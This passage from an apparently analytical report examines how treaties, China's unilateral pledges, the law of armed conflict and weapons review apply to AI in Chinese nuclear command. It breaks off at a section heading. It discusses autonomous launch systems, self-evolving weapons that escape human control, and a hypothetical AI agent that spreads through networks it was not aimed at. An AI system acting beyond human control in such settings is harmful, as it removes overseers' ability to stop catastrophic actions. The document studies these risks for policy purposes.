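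A country that has signed but not ratified a treaty must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it has made clear that it does not intend to become a party. This limited duty is codified in Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. If the treaty is meant to ban all nuclear explosions, a full-scale nuclear test would plainly violate the duty. A tiny experimental explosion probably would too, though that is less obvious.

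China claims to do more than Article 18 requires. In its April 2026 report, the ministry states that China has kept to its testing moratorium and has done nothing "contrary to the provisions of the Treaty". China has agreed to build 11 stations and a laboratory for the treaty's worldwide monitoring network, and has finished all of them except one station, in Beijing. Since 2020 it has been the second-largest contributor to the treaty's budget. *The Chinese white paper on arms control in the “new era”* (Pascolini, 2025), from the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, points out that China has not explained why it has never ratified the treaty. The usual explanation is that it is waiting for the United States to ratify first.

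American officials dispute China's account of its nuclear testing. On 30 October 2025 Trump announced that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with others, and three days later he accused China, among other countries, of testing in secret. According to the Arms Control Association, a Chinese spokesperson replied by calling on Washington to honour its obligations under the treaty and its moratorium. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020. China rejected the accusation. The head of the organization that runs the monitoring network said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time, although a very small or well-muffled explosion could escape detection.

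The public evidence is inconclusive. Inspectors could visit a suspected site if the treaty were in force, but China and the United States have both helped prevent that by not ratifying it.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty does not cover AI in nuclear command, because it regulates nuclear explosions and not how a state decides to cause one in war. It is slightly more relevant to AI in weapons design, because its preamble expresses the hope of constraining the improvement of nuclear weapons, and AI could help designers improve them through simulation. But the negotiators did not ban computer simulation, even though they knew that nuclear powers planned to replace testing with it.

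### What the silence of the treaties allows

The main arms control agreements that might apply to China's nuclear forces compare as follows:

| Agreement | China's position | What it regulates | Effect on AI in nuclear command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Party | Spread of nuclear weapons, and disarmament talks | No limit, though Article VI could support talks on it |
| Test-ban treaty | Signed, not ratified | Nuclear explosions | None |
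| Outer Space Treaty | Party | Nuclear weapons in orbit | None on warning satellites |
| Seabed Treaty | Party | Nuclear weapons fixed to the seabed | None, and it would not cover a nuclear-armed drone moving through the water |
| Protocols to nuclear-weapon-free zones | Ratified | Nuclear strikes and threats against countries in the zones | Cover the strike, whatever caused it |
| 2009 agreement with Russia | Extended in 2020 for ten years | Advance notice of missile and rocket launches | No limit, but the notices could help software recognize a harmless launch |

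China is also a party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which governments have been discussing autonomous weapons.

Article I of the NPT bars a nuclear-weapon state from transferring nuclear weapons, or "control over such weapons", to "any recipient whatsoever". The article is about giving weapons to other states or groups, and a program in China's own command post belongs to China, so letting it launch missiles would be hard to describe as a transfer of control. The argument for a transfer would be stronger if a foreign supplier could operate the program remotely, because there would then be a real recipient.

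None of the Chinese official texts discussed here argues that silence in the treaties leaves China free to use AI in nuclear command. If its lawyers wanted to make that case, it would probably run like this:

1. A state may do whatever international law does not forbid. In the field of arms this has strong support. In 1986, in a case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice found that only rules a state has accepted can limit its armaments.
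2. The treaties that China has accepted do not regulate how a nuclear-armed state detects attacks, makes decisions or sends orders.
3. No unwritten rule fills the gap, because the states with nuclear weapons have not accepted one.
4. So China may use AI anywhere in its nuclear command.

The second premise is correct, and the third is fairly safe for now. A direct rule would resemble Resolution 80/23, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), which demands human control over nuclear command systems. But the resolution is not binding, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it. Several of these states do promise human control, and their promises could eventually help form customary law if they came to regard it as a legal duty, but at present they treat it as policy.

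However, the conclusion is too broad. The premises show only that these treaties do not forbid AI in nuclear command. Other law might forbid it, especially the law of armed conflict, which applies to any weapon or method a state uses.

The counter-argument begins from the purpose of the NPT:

1. States must interpret a treaty in good faith and in the light of its object and purpose. This is in Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, which China joined in 1997.
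2. One purpose of the NPT is to prevent nuclear war. Its preamble speaks of the need "to make every effort to avert the danger of such a war".
3. AI in nuclear command, at least where it displaces human judgement, makes nuclear war more likely.
4. So the NPT forbids it.

The first two premises are sound. The third is partly a factual question on which Chinese strategists disagree, since some expect AI to reduce false alarms. It is most convincing for a system that could launch by itself. But even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because treaty interpretation must start from a provision and no article of the NPT deals with command systems. The argument is also too broad. If every practice that raised the risk of nuclear war violated the treaty, silo-based missiles, launch on warning and missile defence might violate it too.

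Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires negotiations on "effective measures" to end the arms race and move towards disarmament, which could reasonably include limits on AI in nuclear command. On that reading, China and the other four nuclear-weapon states recognised by the treaty must discuss such limits in good faith, but they don't have to accept any particular rule.

China would find it awkward to reject all arguments based on a treaty's purpose, because it uses them itself against AUKUS and Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence system. The ministry's April 2026 report says Golden Dome contravenes "the spirit of the Outer Space Treaty" because it would put interceptors in orbit. The treaty bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, but the interceptors would be conventional. By the same reasoning, another government could argue that a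 Chinese launch computer contravenes the spirit of the NPT. China's best reply is that AUKUS, unlike a launch computer, involves nuclear material and inspections, which the NPT regulates. That distinction would be fair, but it relies more on the NPT's text than on its purpose.

The Chinese government tends to treat new technology as a reason for new rules. In the 2025 white paper, the State Council Information Office complains of "the absence of international rules" in emerging fields and wants the UN to develop them by broad consensus. That fits the view that the old treaties do not cover AI. It also leaves China's command systems without treaty limits until governments agree on new rules.

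Chinese commentary on the white paper does little to clarify the legal position. Mokry's representative example is Guo Xiaobing, an arms control specialist at a research institute affiliated with the Ministry of State Security. Guo blames American missile defence and the collapse of older treaties for the poor state of arms control, and presents China as a stabilizing force. His argument is political and does not depend on treaty interpretation.

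### Which of China's promises are law

Governments often make promises without meaning to create a legal duty. The leading case on when a promise does create one began in 1973, when Australia and New Zealand sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. French leaders then announced that the tests would stop. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that these announcements bound France because it had made them publicly and, in the Court's view, intended to be bound, even though no other country had accepted them or given anything in return. The Court added that statements limiting a state's freedom should be interpreted restrictively.

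In 2006 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, turned this and later cases into ten guiding principles. Xue Hanqin, who later became a judge at the Court, was its Chinese member at the time. For China's promises, the principles come down to these questions:

- Did someone with the power to bind the state, such as its president or foreign minister, make the promise publicly?
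- Is it clear and specific?
- Do its content, the circumstances and the reactions of other states show an intention to be bound?

A government may not withdraw a binding declaration arbitrarily, and withdrawing is harder to justify if other countries have relied on it.

| Promise | Form | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| No nuclear strikes on countries in nuclear-weapon-free zones | Ratified protocols | Binding |
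| No first use against Russia | 1994 joint statement, repeated in a 2001 treaty | Binding through the treaty |
| No nuclear strikes on any non-nuclear state | Public declaration, 1995 | Probably binding |
| No first use against anyone | Public pledge since 1964 | Arguable |
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Joint affirmation with the US president, 2024 | Political |

The protocols are treaties, so they need no special test. China has ratified those for Latin America and the Caribbean, the South Pacific, Africa and Central Asia, and offers to be the first nuclear-weapon state to sign the one for Southeast Asia. These commitments could become uncomfortable for China. The Arms Control Association reports that Australian officials acknowledged in December 2025 that visiting American submarines might one day carry nuclear cruise missiles, though the officials argue that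 such visits would not be the "stationing" that the South Pacific treaty forbids. American nuclear weapons would then be in a country that China has promised by treaty never to attack with its own.

The Chinese government's 2025 white paper and *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* both describe China's 1994 statement with Russia as a promise not to use nuclear weapons first against each other or target them at each other. The ministry's April 2026 report mentions only the targeting promise, probably because the paragraph is a list of such promises. The omission has little legal importance, because the two countries repeated the no-first-use promise in Article 2 of their 2001 friendship treaty, which they extended in 2021. Russia is therefore the only nuclear-armed state to which China clearly has a legal obligation of no first use.

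The 1995 security assurances are the strongest of the unilateral promises. In its *Statement on security assurances* (1995), China "undertakes" not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states or nuclear-weapon-free zones "at any time or under any circumstances". The language is clear, and China had the statement circulated as a document of both the General Assembly and the Security Council. The Security Council took note of this statement and similar ones from the other four nuclear powers in April 1995, and a month later NPT members agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely. Many non-nuclear states had wanted such assurances, so they can plausibly claim to have relied on them when they agreed to the extension.

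The main evidence against the promise being legally binding is that China keeps asking for a treaty on the subject. China's *Security assurances* (2024), a paper for the NPT's members, repeats the promise and states China's support for negotiating "an international legal instrument". Perhaps Chinese officials think the existing promise is not law. But a treaty would also bind the other nuclear powers, whose assurances have exceptions, so China has a reason to want one even if it considers its own promise binding.

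The general no-first-use pledge is harder to judge. It is the first point of the same 1995 statement and uses the same verb, "undertakes". China has repeated it at the highest level for more than 60 years. On paper it meets the requirements of publicity and authority at least as well as the French announcements did. But other nuclear powers have reacted differently from the non-nuclear states. They have not changed their forces in reliance on the pledge, and many of their officials doubt it. China usually calls it a "policy" or a "principle", and has sought a treaty to make it mutual since 1994. Pascolini regards it as a unilateral political statement that nobody can verify. A promise can be binding without being verifiable, but the other objections make the case for a legal obligation weaker than it is for the security assurances.

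If the pledge is binding, the rule of restrictive interpretation would help China defend launch on warning. A court unsure what "first use" means would lean towards the reading that leaves China more freedom, so it might accept a launch against a real attack that had not yet landed. It could hardly accept a launch against an attack that did not exist. Such a launch would be an act of China's armed forces even if software had recommended or started it, and an honest mistake is not one of the standard excuses in the law of state responsibility. The same applies to a mistaken strike on a country in a nuclear-weapon-free zone. These promises therefore apply to launches that AI recommends or starts, but they do not restrict which warning systems China builds.

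China does not accept the International Court of Justice's compulsory jurisdiction, so no country could easily take it to court over these treaties and pledges. The legal status of a promise mainly affects what China would have to explain, and to whom, if it changed its mind.

Of the five promises, only the Lima statement is about human control, and it is the weakest in law. Xi had the authority to bind China, and the statement was public. But he and Biden affirmed "the need to maintain" human control, which expresses a shared view more than an undertaking. In a 1986 judgment on a border dispute between Burkina Faso and Mali, the Court was reluctant to find a binding unilateral promise where two countries could have made an agreement. The United States and China could have made one in Lima and chose not to. There is also no sign that either government regards the other as legally bound.

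China has since given the Lima statement a little more weight. Its April 2026 report to the NPT conference repeats the sentence in official English, and the key words match the White House's. This weakens the inference that the government was distancing itself from the statement when it left the sentence out of the 2025 white paper. The report also presents the commitment to nearly all the world's governments, not only to Washington. But the ministry placed it among confidence-building measures, well away from the paragraph on how China commands its nuclear forces, and worded it as a report of what the two leaders had affirmed. If China wanted to be bound, it could do so without negotiating a treaty, by issuing a new declaration, modelled on its 1995 one, in which it "undertakes" that a human will always make the decision.

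## The law of armed conflict applied to AI and nuclear weapons

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs how states fight once a war has begun. It applies to a nuclear strike that software helped to plan just as it applies to an infantry attack. China joined the most detailed treaty in this field in 1983 and, unlike Britain and France, did not exclude nuclear weapons from it, so on paper it has accepted tighter limits on its nuclear weapons than either of them. China insists that military AI must obey this law but hesitates to apply it to cyberattacks.

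### Four rules and a nuclear strike

Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim at combatants and military objectives, such as missile silos and airbases, but never at civilians. They also may not use a weapon that they cannot direct at a military target.

Proportionality prohibits an attack, even on a military target, if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. A silo in a desert and a bunker under a city are both military targets, but a nuclear strike on the bunker could kill a million people.

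Precautions are the practical steps attackers take to comply with the rules of distinction and proportionality. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to check the target and choose weapons and methods that reduce the harm to civilians. They must also call off the attack if they learn that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile, so in practice the duty to call off an attack ends at launch.

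The Russian delegate Friedrich Martens proposed what became known as the Martens clause at the Hague peace conference of 1899. Under the clause, civilians and combatants remain protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties don't cover. This weakens the argument that China may use AI however it likes in nuclear command because no treaty forbids it.

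The UN Charter, rather than these rules, governs whether a state may use force at all, and it allows self-defence against an armed attack. Suppose a warning program reports an attack that is not happening, and China fires at a remote airbase in response. China would have violated the Charter, because nobody had attacked it, but the strike might still satisfy distinction and proportionality. If the warning was right but a targeting program misidentified a town as an airbase, China would have had a right to defend itself, and the legal problem would be the choice of target. The law of armed conflict therefore restricts targeting software much more than it restricts early warning.

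### What China accepted in 1983

China is a party to the four Geneva Conventions of 1949. On 14 September 1983 it joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out the rules on attacks (*Accession to the Protocols by the People's Republic of China*, International Review of the Red Cross). The protocol has bound China since 14 March 1984 (*Contracting Parties/Signatories First Protocol of 1949 Geneva Conventions China*, World Intellectual Property Organization treaty database).

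China made one reservation. It did not accept Article 88(2), on cooperation in extraditing people suspected of serious violations, explaining that its legislation had "no provisions concerning extradition". It made no statement about nuclear weapons. In April 1986 the British government told the House of Lords that it had "no record of any reservation which relates to nuclear weapons" from any country that had joined, according to Hansard (1986).

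When Britain and the United States signed the protocol in 1977, they stated that its new rules would not cover nuclear weapons, but neither had ratified it by 1986. Several other countries made similar statements when they joined later. In the declarations collected by WIPO, Canada states that the new rules "do not regulate or prohibit the use of nuclear weapons". Belgium and Germany limit the rules to conventional weapons, and France does the same in stronger terms. Britain repeated its position when it ratified in 1998. Its military manual, quoted in *Published national doctrines of nuclear weapon states*, applies the general principles of the law to nuclear weapons, but not the protocol's new rules.

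| State | Additional Protocol I | Statement excluding nuclear weapons | Took part in the 1996 World Court case |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Party since 1983 | No | No |
| Russia | Party since 1989 | No | Yes |
| Britain | Party since 1998 | Yes | Yes |
| France | Party since 2001 | Yes | Yes |
| United States | Signed, never ratified | Yes, on signing | Yes |

Only some of the protocol's rules depend on whether a state made a statement about nuclear weapons. Boothby (2019), in *Law, Targeting and Nuclear Operations*, finds that all states must take constant care to spare civilians in nuclear operations and must follow more detailed rules on precautions. Certain additional rules apply only to parties to the protocol that, like China, made no nuclear statement.

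Article 51's ban on reprisals against civilians is probably the protocol's most awkward new rule for China. A reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act that a state commits to make an enemy stop breaking the law. China has promised to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation, and outside analysts have often assumed that its small, older force was aimed at cities. If the ban applies to nuclear weapons, China could not lawfully destroy an American city in reprisal for the United States destroying a Chinese one. Britain and France attached statements that keep some room for such a response, but China did not. Under the ban, Chinese software that ranked options for retaliation would have to leave out attacks on the civilian population, even after an enemy had attacked Chinese civilians.

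China could reply that the protocol's new rules were never meant for nuclear weapons. The conference that drafted it held no substantive debate on nuclear weapons, and Belgium and France base their declarations partly on that drafting history. This is a respectable argument, but the protocol's text contains no exception for nuclear weapons. The argument also raises the question of why so many NATO members thought they needed to make a statement. China's State Council Information Office does not mention the law of armed conflict in the nuclear chapter of its 2025 white paper, so the government's position on these rules remains unclear.

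### The 1996 opinion and its Chinese judge

In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Twenty-eight states sent written statements and 22 spoke at the hearings. The United States, Russia, Britain and France did both, and the American, Russian and British lawyers all accepted that the law of armed conflict governs nuclear weapons. China sent no statement and did not speak, so it did not have to explain how the law applies to its own weapons.

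The International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) is an advisory opinion, which carries authority but does not bind states. The judges found unanimously that any use of nuclear weapons must be compatible with the law of armed conflict. By 11 votes to 3, they found no comprehensive ban. They split seven to seven on the central paragraph, which passed on the president's casting vote. It holds that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would "generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict, but that the Court could not decide whether it would be lawful in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" in which a state's survival was at stake.

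The tied vote did not neatly divide supporters of nuclear weapons from opponents. Three of the seven dissenters thought the law already banned nuclear weapons completely, while Rosalyn Higgins, the British judge, objected that the Court had left the question unanswered.

Shi Jiuyong, the Chinese judge, voted for the paragraph. But in *Declaration of Judge Shi*, Shi (1996) objects to the role the Court gave nuclear deterrence in its reasoning. The Court wrote that it could not ignore a policy that an "appreciable section of the international community" had adhered to. Shi replies that deterrence is a political matter with no legal significance for whether customary law bans nuclear weapons. He argues that law should regulate deterrence, "not vice versa". He adds that the states relying on deterrence were a small part of a community of more than 185 legally equal members.

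Shi did not object to the Court's other reason for leaving the question open, which was a state's right to survive. On Shi's approach, the exception would rest on survival alone, and a state could not widen it by citing the long practice of deterrence. This fits China's criticism of American nuclear guarantees for allies, since Shi treats reliance on the "nuclear umbrella" as just another policy. It is harder to reconcile with China's own arsenal, because the white paper also describes China's weapons as a means to "deter other countries". Shi wrote as an independent judge, and the declaration is not evidence of how Chinese legal scholars in general interpret the extreme circumstance.

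China's no-first-use pledge depends on who used nuclear weapons first, while the Court's exception depends on how much danger the state is in. If an enemy used one small nuclear weapon against a Chinese warship far out at sea, the pledge would allow a nuclear reply, but China's survival would probably not be at stake. If China were losing a conventional war so badly that the state might collapse, the Court's doubt might cover a nuclear strike, but the pledge would forbid it. Following the pledge would therefore not by itself make a Chinese nuclear strike lawful.

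A program that overstated an attack, reporting 200 incoming missiles when there were two, could convince leaders that the state was about to be destroyed. They might sincerely believe they were in an extreme circumstance, but the Court wrote about circumstances in which survival "would be at stake" and did not consider mistaken beliefs.

AI could also make some nuclear strikes easier to defend legally. Britain argued to the Court that a low-yield weapon used against warships on the high seas, or troops in sparsely populated areas, might kill few civilians. Better guidance supports that argument because it allows smaller warheads. The radius of severe blast damage grows with the cube root of a weapon's yield, so if AI halved a missile's typical miss distance, a warhead one-eighth as powerful could threaten the same silo, and its blast would cover about a quarter of the area. But the Court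 was unconvinced about small weapons, because none of the states defending such uses had said precisely what circumstances would justify them or whether limited use would tend to escalate.

The opinion also shows that the Martens clause by itself is likely to do little to restrict AI in nuclear command. The Court called the clause an effective way to deal with rapid changes in military technology and used it to confirm that humanitarian law covers nuclear weapons, but did not derive a ban from it. The Court also found that a long series of General Assembly resolutions condemning nuclear weapons fell short of proving a customary ban, partly because many states had voted against them or abstained. Resolution 80/23 has the same weakness. A lawyer could still cite the resolution, along with the Lima statement, as evidence that public conscience rejects a machine that launches nuclear weapons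 by itself.

### Whether a machine can apply distinction and proportionality

The Chinese scholars Li Qiang and Xie Dan wrote *Legal regulation of AI weapons under international humanitarian law* (2019) for a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). They argue that a machine can hardly recognize whether a person is willing to fight, or understand the historical, cultural or religious value of an object. They therefore do not expect AI weapons to respect military necessity and proportionality, and they want a total ban on highly lethal, highly autonomous AI weapons. They concede that this part of their case is an ethical argument and may not persuade lawyers.

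In 2013 the American legal scholar Michael Schmitt made the best-known opposing case, arguing that an autonomous weapon is not unlawful in itself just because it cannot make fine judgements. A commander can use it where such judgements are not needed, for example against tanks in an empty desert. Humans can also set limits in advance on how much civilian harm the machine may risk. Other defenders of autonomy add that machines do not panic or seek revenge.

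Recognizing whether someone is willing to fight matters less for nuclear weapons than for a robot soldier, because a missile silo can't surrender and planners can check its coordinates years ahead. Proportionality is the harder problem because it requires both an estimate and a value judgement. Software may well estimate better than people how many civilians would die from blast and fallout in a given wind. But deaths and military advantage have no common unit, so someone has to decide how many deaths would be excessive.

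Planners could make that decision in peacetime and let a program apply it. But the facts change, especially for a country that retaliates. Suppose Chinese planners judged that destroying an American silo would justify 5,000 civilian deaths because the silo held a missile that could hit China. Once the missile has launched, destroying the silo would achieve much less but kill just as many people. A program working from the old plan would still recommend the strike. One with good satellite data could mark the silo as empty, which would help the leadership comply with the law. Such a program would be most useful if it explained why the target had lost its value and left the choice to a person.

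Whether humans make the proportionality judgement depends largely on what the leadership approves. If the Central Military Commission approves a list of targets with estimated casualties, humans have made the judgement, even if they relied heavily on software. If it approves only "retaliation" and a program picks the targets, the judgement is left to the program, which Li and Xie think cannot make it.

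### Who is responsible for a machine's error

Li and Xie insist that humans bear the responsibility. An AI weapon is not a combatant and cannot take on legal responsibility, and people should not use a machine's error to escape their own. They report that many Chinese researchers place the main responsibility for wrongful targeting on the end users, ahead of the designers, manufacturers and programmers. If a weapon is fully autonomous, the people who decided to use it, normally senior commanders and civilian officials, would be criminally responsible for serious violations, and their state would also bear responsibility.

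Applied to nuclear weapons, this would make the Central Military Commission responsible for a fully automatic launch system, including any launch its members never individually approved. It also gives some legal meaning to the white paper's statement that humans must take "the ultimate responsibility".

Li and Xie offer a weak legal basis for holding users responsible first. They rely on Article 35 of Additional Protocol I, which limits a country's choice of weapons and methods in war but doesn't divide blame between a general and a programmer. They also include programmers in the duty to take precautions under Article 57, but the detailed obligations in that article fall on those who "plan or decide upon" an attack. That description does not fit well with an engineer who trained a model five years earlier.

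Criminal responsibility would also be hard to establish, because the gravest offences under the protocol generally require that a person acted wilfully and knew what the attack would do. A leader who believed a program's false report that a target was military would probably not meet that standard, but one who had ignored years of warnings about the program might, if a court were willing to treat that recklessness as intent.

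It is also hard to see which court would try a Chinese leader. China has not joined the International Criminal Court, and its one reservation to Additional Protocol I concerns extradition. The original reason for that reservation largely disappeared when China passed an extradition law in 2000, but that law bars the extradition of Chinese citizens.

State responsibility is simpler than individual responsibility. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a country at war is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, including deploying weapons. Pacholska (2022), in the *Israel Law Review*, accepts that some military AI causes conceptual problems for individual responsibility but argues that it raises no unique issues for state responsibility. This argument is persuasive, since faulty software would not excuse China here, just as it would not excuse a breach of its no-first-use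 pledge.

Li and Xie nevertheless think that existing law "does not fully respond" to AI weapons. They want a new convention that would set design standards, hold states responsible for how they design and program highly autonomous weapons, and penalize unlawful transfers. They also want states to give designers legal advisers and to adopt national transparency mechanisms, with the leaders in AI setting an example. China is one of those leaders, so the proposal would require action from Beijing as well as Washington.

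The ICRC's *China* (2025) describes a panel that the ICRC and Tsinghua University held in Beijing in July 2025, where Chinese, European and American participants discussed the need for effective global regulation. *AI自主性武器系統之國際規範秩序*, by the Taiwanese political scientist 林昕璇 (2024), compares Chinese, American, German and other definitions of autonomous weapons. It concludes that the deadlocked proposals in the UN weapons talks can no longer deal adequately with the risks, and recommends rules for military algorithms based on meaningful human control and accountability.

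The disagreement with Pacholska is narrower than it looks, because a rule on who is responsible after an unlawful attack does not specify how reliable a system must be beforehand. For nuclear weapons, the rules that apply beforehand matter far more, because an attack might leave few people to compensate and few institutions to award compensation.

### Weapons review

The main existing rule that applies before a weapon reaches the battlefield is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. A country that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Li and Xie turn this into four questions:

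1. Does a specific treaty ban the weapon, as the Chemical Weapons Convention bans poison gas?
2. Would it cause unnecessary suffering, or widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment?
3. Is it likely to have indiscriminate effects?
4. Is it compatible with the Martens clause?

Most nuclear weapons would be difficult to defend on the questions about the environment and indiscriminate effects. Britain and France can argue that the protocol's new rules do not apply to nuclear weapons. China has not taken that position, so going by the treaty's text, it should review each new type of nuclear missile and any new AI that guides one.

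It is less clear that Article 36 covers AI in nuclear command. A program that picks targets could count as a means or method of warfare, because it shapes how China attacks. A program that classifies infrared signals from a satellite is much harder to fit into either category, even though an error in it could start a nuclear war. Software also changes after the first review. If engineers retrain a model every month, somebody has to decide when it has become a new weapon. A system that keeps learning in use is even harder to review, because the system in use is no longer the one the reviewers approved. This is one reason self-directed evolution appears in China's five-feature definition of an unacceptable autonomous weapon.

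China has published little about how it carries out legal reviews of weapons. Li and Xie explain the criteria but don't describe a Chinese procedure. In the white paper, the State Council Information Office describes a "necessity to establish" a quality control system and a mechanism for responding to the risks of military AI, along with education in military ethics. This wording suggests that the quality control system was not yet complete in November 2025. Even if a quality check establishes that a weapon works as its designers intended, a legal review must still determine whether using it that way is lawful.

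Article 36 does not oblige China to publish its reviews, and secrecy is not evidence that it fails to conduct them. But China could publish a general description of its review procedure without disclosing the results for particular weapons, as Britain did in 2016.

In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, Chinese diplomats have accepted that national reviews are useful but argued that they are not enough. The argument has some force, because each state reviews its own weapons by its own standards, usually in secret, and a state that fears falling behind has a reason to approve what it has built. Reviews also cover one weapon at a time, but some of the danger comes from how two countries' systems react to each other. Li and Xie's proposal for common design standards would address part of these problems.

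Supporters of national reviews reply that the existing rules are sound and that states should concentrate on applying them well. They can also point out that a new treaty would face the same secrecy, since each country would still have to inspect its own software. China's position would be more convincing if the government revealed more about what it already does under Article 36. Other governments cannot tell whether Beijing has found reviews inadequate in practice or prefers to discuss a treaty that may never be concluded.

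### An AI cyberattack on a nuclear command network

The white paper's section on AI requires military AI to be "conducted in accordance with International Humanitarian Law". Its section on cyberspace describes a "prudent approach" to applying the same law there, and calls for governments to write new rules "when condition permits". Both sections apply to an AI program that breaks into an enemy's network.

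Chinese diplomats have usually explained their caution by warning that applying the laws of war to cyberspace could make cyberwar seem legitimate and turn the internet into a battlefield. The usual answer is that these laws limit war without legitimizing it. In 2021 a UN expert group that included a Chinese member agreed that recalling humanitarian principles "by no means legitimizes or encourages conflict", though it also wanted further study of how and when those principles apply. In 1996 the World Court held that the law covers every kind of weapon, including those not yet invented, which also makes China's position harder to defend.

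Suppose that during a war over Taiwan, an American AI agent enters the network that carries orders to China's missile brigades. It finds its own route from machine to machine and spreads into a civilian telephone company. The white paper's two statements would lead to different legal complaints:

| Question | If the AI statement applies | If the cyberspace statement applies |
|---|---|---|
| Is the command network a lawful target? | Yes, as a military objective | China has not accepted the rule that would make it one |
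| May the attack spread to the telephone company? | Not if the effect is indiscriminate or excessive | China could object that it violates sovereignty |
| Must the attacker be able to stop the agent? | As far as feasible | No clear rule |
| Would the same limits apply to a Chinese agent? | Yes | Uncertain |

China's caution makes more sense in light of the first row. If the law of armed conflict applies fully in cyberspace, an enemy may lawfully attack China's nuclear command network in wartime, and Beijing has good reason not to concede that. In the white paper, Beijing condemns cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and promises "all necessary measures" against attacks on its own. But by doubting that the law applies, China also weakens its grounds for complaining when an attack harms its hospitals or telephone users.

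The two statements can be reconciled. China could hold that humanitarian law governs every weapon, including an AI agent, once a war is under way, and that its caution concerns only whether a cyberattack by itself can start an armed conflict, which many lawyers also find a hard question. That would be a sensible position, but the white paper does not adopt it. A Chinese commander who wanted more freedom could argue that the statement on cyberspace is more specific and should prevail.

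Even if the law of armed conflict applied in full, it would leave gaps. Many of its detailed rules cover only an "attack", which Additional Protocol I defines as an act of violence. An AI agent that burned out a power supply would probably be carrying out an attack. Lawyers disagree about whether blocking messages for an hour would count as one, although an hour without communications could matter more to a nuclear command than a broken generator.

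Proportionality is hard to apply to the worst outcome, in which the intrusion makes China's leaders believe a nuclear strike is coming and they launch. Millions of civilians might die. The attacker would have to count that harm if it was an expected result of the intrusion, but it would come about through the other side's decision, and the law has no settled way to weigh such a chain of events. The rules on attacks also don't apply outside an armed conflict, where an intrusion raises questions of sovereignty and the UN Charter instead. Jiang's suggestion that the two countries promise not to attack the AI in each other's nuclear command systems would address the danger more directly, because it would not depend on whether a war had begun or on what counts as an attack.

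## Autonomous weapons: what China would ban and whether a nuclear system would qualify

China has supported a treaty against some autonomous weapons since 2016, but the ban it proposes covers only weapons that combine five features. It would not cover software that classifies missile warnings, a system that launches when the leadership is dead, or an uncrewed submarine with nuclear weapons. All three would probably fall outside the treaty anyway, because China wants to negotiate it under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

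That convention dates from 1980 and works through five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon or danger. China has joined all of them. The 128 parties have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than ten years. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a result.

### From the 2016 paper to the 2022 paper

In *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016), China urged governments to agree on what a lethal autonomous weapon is, warned of the danger to civilians, and supported a legally binding protocol. In April 2018 it submitted another paper, which defined these weapons by five features but did not include support for a binding agreement.

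A few days later, on 13 April, the Chinese delegation said it wanted a new protocol after all, "to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons systems". It stressed that the ban should cover only use, according to *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS. The same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

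A ban on use alone suits a country that is developing such weapons, but it has a precedent in the Convention's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which bans their use and transfer but not their development. Development is also very hard to police, since much of the software in an autonomous weapon has other uses. A ban on use would be almost useless against a "dead hand", the automatic launch system discussed earlier. Such a system deters by existing, and unless switching it on counted as use, a country would not break the ban until the system launched its missiles.

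In December 2021 China submitted a broader position paper, on military AI in general, to the Convention's sixth review conference. China asked governments to keep weapons under human control and to make sure that people could suspend their operation.

China's most detailed statement is its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, to be banned, and acceptable ones, to be regulated. The paper uses the five features only to identify the weapons to ban, whereas in 2018 China used them to define lethal autonomous weapons as a whole, so a weapon that lacked one of them did not count. China also returned to the idea of a binding instrument and did not repeat its earlier position that the ban should cover only use. It asked only for "self-restraint" in research and development.

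### The five features

These are the features of an unacceptable weapon in the 2022 paper:

1. **Lethality:** "sufficient lethal payload (charge) and means".
2. **Autonomy:** "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process of executing a task".
3. **Impossibility for termination:** "once started, there is no way to terminate the operation".
4. **Indiscriminate killing:** the weapon "will execute the mission of killing and maiming regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
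5. **Evolution:** by interacting with its surroundings, it can "learn autonomously, expand its functions and capabilities in a degree exceeding human expectations".

The 2018 wording, which *China's position on autonomous weapons* reproduces, is almost the same, except that the fourth feature was then called "indiscriminate effects".

The paper leaves a little doubt about whether a weapon must have all five features. China writes that the features "should include but not limited to" those on the list, which could mean that the list is open and that one or two might be enough. In the next paragraph it proposes a ban on weapons "with all of the five characteristics". Read strictly, that wording makes the five sufficient for a ban but not necessary.

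When Canada questioned the emphasis on lethality in Geneva on 25 July 2022, China insisted that the features "cannot be singled out and must be taken together", in the words of *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons* (Acheson, 2022), a disarmament group's report on the talks. So a weapon must have all five features to qualify. On that reading, the words "not limited to" could make a ban even narrower, because a sixth feature would be another condition for a weapon to meet.

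### Whether the ban would cover anything

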